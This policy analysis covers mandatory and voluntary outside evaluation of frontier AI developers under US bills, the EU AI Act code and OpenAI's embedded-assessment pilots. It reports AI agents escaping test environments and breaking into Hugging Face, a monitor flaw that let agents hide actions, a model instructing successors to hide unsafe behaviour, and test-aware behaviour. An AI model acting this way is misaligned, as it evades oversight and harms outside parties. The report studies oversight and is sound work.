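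The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026 by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would instead give the job to the National Security Agency (NSA). Developers would have to let the NSA examine a model before release and after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

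Under the Gottheimer and Lawler bill, developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. Neither an IVO under the FRONTIER Act nor CAISI under OpenAI's blueprint could make its recommendations binding in this way. But the bill shares a weakness with the blueprint, since a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. The Commerce Department would also have to write regulations before reviews could begin, and MeriTalk gives no date for the first review.

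Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. That is a good argument for having the NSA test whether a model could help build a weapon, since the relevant knowledge may be secret. It is less relevant to checking whether managers follow their own release rules or monitor their models properly. An IVO would examine these practices, but the NSA review apparently would not.

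The system would still be subject to politics if it used private verifiers, though Freedman hopes otherwise. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses the IVOs, and CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department. If an administration can order CAISI's staff to stop work, it can also leave the first IVO licence unsigned, and no developer would have to be assessed until someone signed it.

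## Outside evaluation under the European Union's code of practice

Developers that offer frontier models in Europe already have a duty to use outside evaluators. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine companies that break it. A voluntary code of practice sets out when a developer needs an outside evaluation. The developer can go without one if the new model is similar to an older one, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

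### From the AI Act to the code

The Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to assess and reduce the risks. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a code showing how to do that, and published it on 10 July 2025.

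The code's safety and security chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains the rules on outside evaluation. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

By April 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole code, according to the signatory list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign.

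Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act, and the Commission has said it will check them more strictly, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. It is less clear whether they must use outside evaluators. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says the Act itself requires this. But the detailed rule is in the code, so Meta, which didn't sign, could try to argue that its own tests are enough.

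### What evaluators test and what they receive

Before releasing a model, a signatory must test it and also have independent external evaluators test it. This requirement applies separately to each systemic risk, and four risks must always be covered: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A developer might therefore need biologists for one evaluation and cybersecurity experts for another. It must repeat the full assessment when a model changes materially, and usually every six months for its most capable models, though it can reuse earlier work that still applies.

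The evaluators must get "adequate" access. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, enough computing power and help from the developer's engineers. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, whereas evaluators have often had only a few days. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and the model's answers without permission.

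Evaluators can look inside the model, which in that respect goes further than AAL-1, but they have no right to interview managers or read internal messages. The developer itself checks at least once a year whether it has followed its own framework. The chapter lists third-party auditors among those who could reassure the board about risk management, but only "if available". The evaluators therefore assess the model and do not carry out the kind of compliance audit that another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires of the largest online platforms.

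The developer also ultimately decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, in a report whether and how the evaluators influenced that decision. The developer must attach any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

The chapter also requires the developer, after release, to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable public model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must publish its criteria for choosing these evaluators, may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

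An evaluator counts as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. On a strict reading, this could exclude a small group that gets most of its income from one developer's fees. A less obvious problem, which Koivula and Tlaie point out, is that experts who used to work at AI companies may still own shares they can't yet sell.

### Security reviews are easier to avoid

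A signatory must protect its models against theft and get assurance that the protection works. But the chapter calls for independent external validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate". A large developer with a good security department could conclude that it never needs an outside review, even though expertise doesn't make a department independent.

Developers still have to attack their own defences regularly and offer rewards to people who find faults. None of the security rules applies to a model less capable than one anybody can download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

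### When a new model resembles an old one

A developer can skip the outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code's publication, or have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

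The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any difference in its behaviour or safeguards that would make it materially more dangerous.

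The exception is mostly useful for smaller models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer releasing Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three sizes of Anthropic's Claude. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them. Testing all three equally would take evaluators away from the most capable model.

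A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference for comparison even if no outsider tested it under the code. The drafters named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. A developer could therefore skip outside evaluation of a later model if its own comparison showed that the model was no more capable than one of these. A new frontier model would normally still need outside evaluation because it would score higher.

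If a reference model loses its status, for example because the developer learns that it is unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the evaluations it skipped. If the discovery also suggests that the newer model is dangerous, other parts of the chapter require the developer to reassess the risk and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

### When the developer can't find an evaluator

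A developer can also release a model without an outside evaluation if it searched early but failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. The chapter's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 business days. With another 20 business days for testing, the developer would need to start searching at least eight weeks before release.

The European duty to get an outside evaluation already applies to every new model, and it is postponed only if the developer searches for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. If an evaluator later becomes available, the developer can't use its earlier failed search as an excuse for its next model. The FRONTIER Act's assessments, by contrast, would have to wait for the first licensed verifier.

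A developer without an outside evaluator must still run its own tests to the same scientific standard, tell the AI Office why it had no evaluator, and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose the developer's limit for a model is a 20-percentage-point increase in a beginner's chance of completing a step in making a pathogen. Its own tests find an increase of 15 points, and it normally adds 3 for uncertainty, for a total of 18. If it adds another 3 because no outsider checked the result, the total is 21 and it needs better safeguards before release. If it adds only 1, the total is 19 and it can release the model.

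The chapter doesn't specify how much to add to the safety margin, though the developer has to justify the margin to the AI Office. It also doesn't limit how often a developer can use the exception. A developer could offer low pay or an inconvenient schedule, receive no suitable applications and truthfully report that it found nobody. The AI Office would have to judge whether the search was serious.

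A model released this way might become the reference for later ones, since it could have gone through the rest of the assessment. Outsiders might then test neither the original nor its smaller successors before release. But the failed-search exception applies only before release, so the developer would still have to let outside evaluators examine the original model afterward.

### How the wording changed

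The code's first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The draft named the AI Office and third parties as possible testers. The final clause requires independent external evaluators and doesn't mention the AI Office as an alternative. It is also more specific than "sufficient", describing the access, time and qualifications evaluators need and when a developer can do without them.

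The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. The final version has ten and puts most of the detail on outside evaluation in an appendix. The drafters may have merged commitments rather than weakened them, and signatories must follow the appendix too.

Experts had given the drafters good reason to include outside checks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey published during the drafting, identified third-party audits before release as one of three measures that stood out. More than 60% of respondents agreed with such audits for each of four kinds of risk. The drafters say the chapter required difficult trade-offs under legal constraints, but they don't link either exception to a particular company or objection.

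Meta rejected the whole code, so its refusal reveals little about its view of outside evaluators. In July 2026, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work matches the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). By then, civil-society groups were more concerned about enforcement than wording. Researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission that month, urging it to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

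### What the Commission can enforce

The Act postponed enforcement until a year after its duties began. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum is €600 million, far more than Illinois's $1 million for a first violation.

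The Commission may lack the staff to use these powers fully. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The code's drafters had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the Commission has since gained a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts.

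The Commission also started with little experience of the models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission now has the legal power to require access.

### What is known about compliance

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered safety, security and independent external evaluations. Virkkunen said these questions went to about ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms, with guidance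 on how to carry out an external evaluation, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), from the Portuguese news site ECO, reports that by 9 November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. The Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that escaped their test environments. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said formal investigations were a possible later step.

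None of this shows which companies used outside evaluators or how many relied on an exception. Developers send their full reports to the AI Office, and they don't have to include that information in the summaries they publish. The lack of publicly reported violations so far is therefore weak evidence that developers are complying.

The AI Office is also still deciding who counts as a qualified evaluator. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published seven weeks before enforcement began, invited experts to a workshop on 15 July. There, the Office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and experts from 19 organisations asked for clarifications, including on financial independence. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, describes the Office's position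 as its current view, which may change.

Stricter scoring would make each evaluation more trustworthy, but fewer evaluators would qualify, so developers might more often be able to claim that they searched and found none available. Looser scoring would make that claim harder to justify, but developers could then satisfy the code with a weak evaluation.

### The Digital Omnibus and missing standards

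The European Union handled missing standards differently in another part of the same Act, where it delayed the rules. Most of the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which cover sensitive uses such as hiring and credit decisions, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives both new dates.

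When the Commission proposed the package in November 2025, it argued that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. It wanted the rules to start a set time after it confirmed that standards and other help were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. The adopted version keeps only the dates, which gives companies more certainty but means the rules could begin before the standards are finished.

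Digital-rights groups objected that the package weakened protections people had been promised. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring system in early 2027 will lack safeguards that the original timetable would have provided. The delay also favours companies that did little to prepare over those that had already spent money on compliance.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, even though the requirements for their evaluators were unfinished too. There are reasonable grounds for treating these duties differently from the high-risk rules, which affect many businesses, some of them small. Unclear standards could cost those businesses a lot. The code's evaluation duty falls on perhaps 15 large developers, who can ask the AI Office what it expects and can proceed without an outside evaluator if their search for one fails.

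## Voluntary outside reviews and the first embedded evaluators

No American law yet requires a frontier developer to admit an outside evaluator, but some developers have done so by agreement. OpenAI allowed two short reviews in the summer of 2026, and in November it announced agreements with four organisations that would work inside the company. In each case OpenAI made the final decision about what the evaluators could see, so their conclusions depend heavily on terms not set by law.

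### Before evaluators moved in

Outsiders used to do most of their testing shortly before a model's release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's critical safety capabilities and safeguards. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that people in the field now consider such late testing insufficient, because an evaluator who arrives after training can't catch a worrying behaviour as it develops or see how the company's own staff use the model before the public gets it.

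Late testing can even miss the version released to the public. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 under a voluntary arrangement. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the safeguards. It also said its own outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber "jailbreak" (a prompt that defeats a safeguard) they had verified. But the institute could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word.

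By the end of 2025, Anthropic had let METR review a risk report, a kind of document that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, now calls for. METR examined the company's argument about risk more than the behaviour of a model. The review reached only AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, so METR could judge whether the argument was coherent and disagree with parts of it, but could not rule out that Anthropic had omitted an unfavourable result.

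### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit then investigated at OpenAI. They had two days on site at first. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

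The three investigators spent at most 18 working days on site combined. They had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgment than human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote in August that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, concludes that this was not exactly a complete study. That is fair, but the investigators said so themselves, and they were open enough about their methods for readers to discount the findings accordingly. An outside team with six days can probably establish the main events of an incident, but it would have much more trouble showing that nothing else important happened, particularly when AI agents did the reading.

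The investigation also covered only one event. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If that count is right, even a thorough account of the break-in would reveal little about the other 79 incidents.

### A three-week test of OpenAI's monitors

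METR also took part in a second exercise that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, it and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the two researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them devices that never left the building.

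The evaluators found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose those redactions independently. Readers therefore can't tell how much is missing or whether it would change their understanding of the findings.

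The access was deeper than AAL-1 requires, but the review covered only one system as it stood on or before 21 July. Within that scope, the positive findings are strong evidence, because a single working exploit proves that a vulnerability existed. OpenAI says it has repaired all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. The UK institute also did not get to confirm that OpenAI's announced fix worked after it examined GPT-5.5. A right to return and repeat the tests the system failed would let evaluators check such fixes with little extra work, since they already know what to try.

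### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment and give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Employee-level access can mean several things, because a junior engineer and a head of research are both employees, and a large company may let neither of them see everything. According to Mother Jones, METR wrote in October that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Under this more useful definition, an evaluator investigating deception should get whatever OpenAI's own deception researchers get, but not necessarily unrelated records such as payroll.

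On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. In principle, each layer could catch what the previous one missed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor could not use it to compel a company to grant access.

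OpenAI presents its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord, which it says include independent assessments of its safety controls. In a post on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. The difference between the accord commitments and the pledge matters because a company can have a control independently assessed without giving the assessor anything like an employee's access.

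### Apollo's four questions

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The agreement with Apollo Research is the most ambitious of those with known terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them, or their successors, under control.

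The worry about successors has some basis. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, retelling a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out.
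3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, monitors could detect it.

Checking the first claim requires the deepest access. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If a model hid a mistake and still got a high score, training would make it more likely to hide mistakes. Apollo can look for this because it will see the relevant code and data, as well as training runs that include the model's reasoning and scores. It can also query checkpoints saved during training to learn when a behaviour began.

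A clean result on the second claim would be ambiguous. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them, so a model that behaves well in a test might behave worse in ordinary work.

That makes the third claim more informative but harder to establish. Suppose Apollo reads 3,000 randomly chosen records of internal use and finds no attempts at subversion. Even if it would have recognised every attempt, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as in the test of a biological-weapons filter.

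If OpenAI's staff had run a million sessions, there could still have been about 1,000 attempts. Apollo could do better by searching for suspicious records instead of choosing them at random, but it would then depend on whether such search methods work, which is the subject of the fourth claim.

OpenAI has kept considerable control over the evidence. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may struggle to check the reason for withholding a file it hasn't read.

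Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining three claims. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but again it can't ask for them just because a finding looks bad. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. This permission makes the terms better than those METR and Redwood accepted in the summer, since readers will at least know when something important is missing.

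### What employees say

Apollo may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Apollo can't publish information based on a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose that and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

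Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down an experiment. If a log records the change, Apollo can rely on that. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing story. OpenAI could refuse, and readers would learn only that it had refused to confirm something.

There is a decent reason for the attestation rule, since employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a company should have a chance to correct them before publication. But Apollo could meet that concern by printing OpenAI's denial next to the employee's account, as a newspaper would. The rule also lets the company veto testimony that nobody can document.

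### METR, Transluce and Goodfire

METR's agreement is narrower than the one it wanted. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It will be able to query checkpoints from the run and read the monitors' reports and records of the model's attempts at tasks. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities. This matters because an evaluator limited to agreed tests would be unlikely to find a problem nobody had thought of.

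But the agreement covers only one run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, according to thezvi. A model might behave well throughout the selected run and still misbehave in another setting. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in cybersecurity tests. The two organisations have tentatively agreed to a second, broader test of OpenAI's monitors, but they have not yet settled its scope.

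Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will assess OpenAI's tests instead of its models. If OpenAI's tests for deception are weak, good scores on them mean little. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail:

- **Time:** six weeks on site, starting in early December.
- **Access:** a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, with their raw written reasoning. Transluce will also see selected tests of deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, many records from earlier training and testing, and documents that argue a model is safe.
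- **Money:** Transluce and its staff take no payment. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.
- **People:** OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.
- **Disputes:** Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

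Transluce can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This discourages OpenAI from refusing without a good explanation. The protection is modest, since a company willing to accept some bad publicity can still refuse.

The limits on publication are more serious. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information", a category that could include most of what an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Suppose it found that OpenAI's tests missed 5% of deceptive answers from a released model and 40% from an internal one. Transluce could publish only the first figure, and readers would think the tests were much better than they are. The board committee,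 which sits above management, would get both figures in the unredacted findings, but customers and legislators would not.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover more models. It would also show how test results influence decisions to release them, which the first pilot does not. Without that information, Transluce might establish that a test works well and still not know whether managers pay attention to it.

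Goodfire, the fourth organisation, studies the calculations inside AI models. Its researchers will use the company's software to monitor training, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Goodfire describes its access as "deep", and Mother Jones considers its terms the vaguest of the four.

Goodfire's work is also the least like an audit. Goodfire will publish some findings, but the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But a firm that helps to repair a model is badly placed to judge the repair. California's new rules forbid registered auditors from reviewing their own work, so they would probably prevent the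 firm from doing both.

### How far this is from an employee's access

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI says assessors get "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, which is much less than Altman's phrase suggested.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the most specific criticisms. She told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read staff messages on Slack. She thought an actual employee would find it very strange to work without Slack and discuss the company only with approved colleagues.

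Internal messages matter because people write things there that never reach a formal document. A company might state in a safety case that a monitor covers all internal agents, while its engineers have been complaining to each other for a month that it keeps crashing. An evaluator who can search the messages will find the complaints. Without that access, the evaluator would have to know whom to ask, and OpenAI would need to have approved that person.

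OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and it expects to deepen the relationships and help establish good practice. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. According to OpenAI, assessors also have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

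There is no standard yet for embedding evaluators. AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its working conditions, sets minimum conditions for evaluators in general. But OpenAI does not need an industry standard to let six people search its messages. It already has rules for new employees, who also sign confidentiality agreements and might leave for a competitor. Altman made his pledge when there were no more standards than there are now.

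OpenAI has a stronger argument from security. Reuters reported in October that AI companies fear embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and the evaluators may work with several developers. OpenAI's protocols address this risk partly through conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a secure workspace on site. Those measures are more direct than a list of approved contacts, which is unnecessary for a loyal evaluator and wouldn't prevent a disloyal one from learning a lot from an approved researcher.

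Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much. By that standard, the audits required by law in Illinois might not be truly independent, because the developer will choose the auditor, redact the report and control note-taking. The voluntary terms are better in some respects. Transluce can test models, read their reasoning and has editorial control over its report, whereas the Illinois act does not mention testing models. But an Illinois auditor will have a legal right to whatever materials are reasonably necessary, while Transluce can only request them.

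### The October dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. They had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, according to thezvi. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators.

Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's stated reason was improper sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. In what appears to be the same case, SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

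The researchers' public statements focus on what has happened to embedded evaluation. Mikita Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why those negotiations were happening when Altman had already committed publicly, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. All three think the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

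The researchers could have broken a rule about sensitive information and still be right that OpenAI has retreated from its pledge. They have a grievance against the company, but Transluce's description of its own access supports their main claim.

Mowshowitz worries about the effect on other employees. Anyone who wants to tell an evaluator about a problem now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working closely with outsiders. Unless OpenAI makes it very clear what staff may share, many will share nothing, not even things the company would have been happy for them to discuss.

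### Anthropic's commitment

Anthropic made the first pledge, which promised independent evaluators employee-level access, but TecnoAndroid wrote in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first to act on the idea. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, which its critics tend to leave out, because it accepted scrutiny from organisations with a record of publishing unwelcome findings when no law required it to.

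Critics fault OpenAI on whether evaluators can choose whom they interview, read internal messages, and publish findings about models that never leave the company. It is fair to judge Anthropic on the same points, and the last is especially relevant. Boise State Public Radio reports that a recent account of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development has worried people in the field. Any danger from that work would arise inside the company, possibly long before a public release.

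### What the evaluators could conclude

The November agreements improve on earlier practice, because by the end of 2025 outside evaluators had rarely if ever received training data or a view of a model's internal workings. Apollo will now get training data, and Goodfire will apparently get a view of a model's internal workings. Parts of these arrangements resemble AAL-2 or even AAL-3 in the depth of their evidence, but the comparisons in this table are rough because the assurance levels apply to audits of a whole company, and each evaluator here has only a narrow question.

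| Arrangement | Nearest level | A conclusion it could support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of an Anthropic risk report | AAL-1 | The argument is sound if the company's facts are right | Whether the company omitted contrary evidence |
| Hugging Face investigation | AAL-1, with internal records | The main events of one incident | Other incidents, and details the AI analysts missed |
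| METR and Redwood's monitoring pilot | AAL-1, with code access | The monitors had particular flaws in July | Whether the repairs work |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Parts of AAL-2 and AAL-3 | Training on the agreed models did or did not visibly reward subversion | Other models, rare attempts, and undocumented decisions |
| METR at OpenAI | Parts of AAL-2 | Existing tests missed certain misbehaviour in one training run | Other runs, and conduct in internal use |
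| Transluce at OpenAI | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 | The company's tests miss certain kinds of deception | For the public, anything about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Hard to grade | Some causes of unwanted behaviour inside a model | An independent judgment of OpenAI's safeguards |

None of the November agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety framework, which an Illinois auditor will have to determine. Mowshowitz regards checking this as an evaluator's primary job. All four evaluators could finish their work without learning whether OpenAI had released a model before completing the tests it promised. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers the collaborations a reasonable first step towards evaluations with a better scope and fuller permissions.

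Apollo initially called the pilot an ambitious first step, but it may already doubt that it can answer its own questions. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Alex Meinke, its head of research, reportedly said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article does not give a source for the quotation, so the complaint needs confirmation. If it is accurate, Apollo could examine whether that part of the training rewarded subversion, but it would have little basis for judging how OpenAI's models behave when OpenAI's staff use them. Apollo's right to explain its limits publicly would then be the most useful term in the agreement.

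## What audit mandates in other fields show

Lawmakers have ordered independent audits of company accounts, hiring software and social media platforms, and an Indian court has ordered them for factories. Together, these audits faced most of the problems that people now cite as reasons to delay audits of AI developers, including unsettled methods, high costs and too few competent reviewers.

### Sarbanes-Oxley: six delays, then an exemption

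Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to report each year on its internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. Section 404(b) also requires the company's outside auditor to report on whether those controls work.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted detailed rules for Section 404 in June 2003, and larger companies had to comply from late 2004.

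In March 2005 the SEC postponed audits by a year for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, as Koops explained in *One More Year* (2005). It kept postponing them, and Mondaq's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act Section 404(b)* counted the October 2009 extension as the sixth.

The SEC's reasons for delay changed over time. When it extended the deadlines in December 2006, it still had to write guidance for managers on assessing their controls, according to its *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports* (2006). In 2008 it wanted time for the oversight board to finish guidance on auditing small companies, and for a study of costs, which two senators had raised as a concern (Posner, in *Final rules posted for SOX 404(b) extension*). By October 2009 managers had their guidance and auditors had a new standard. SEC staff had also studied whether these were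 making the work more cost-effective, according to a summary by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The SEC still gave small companies another six months to prepare.

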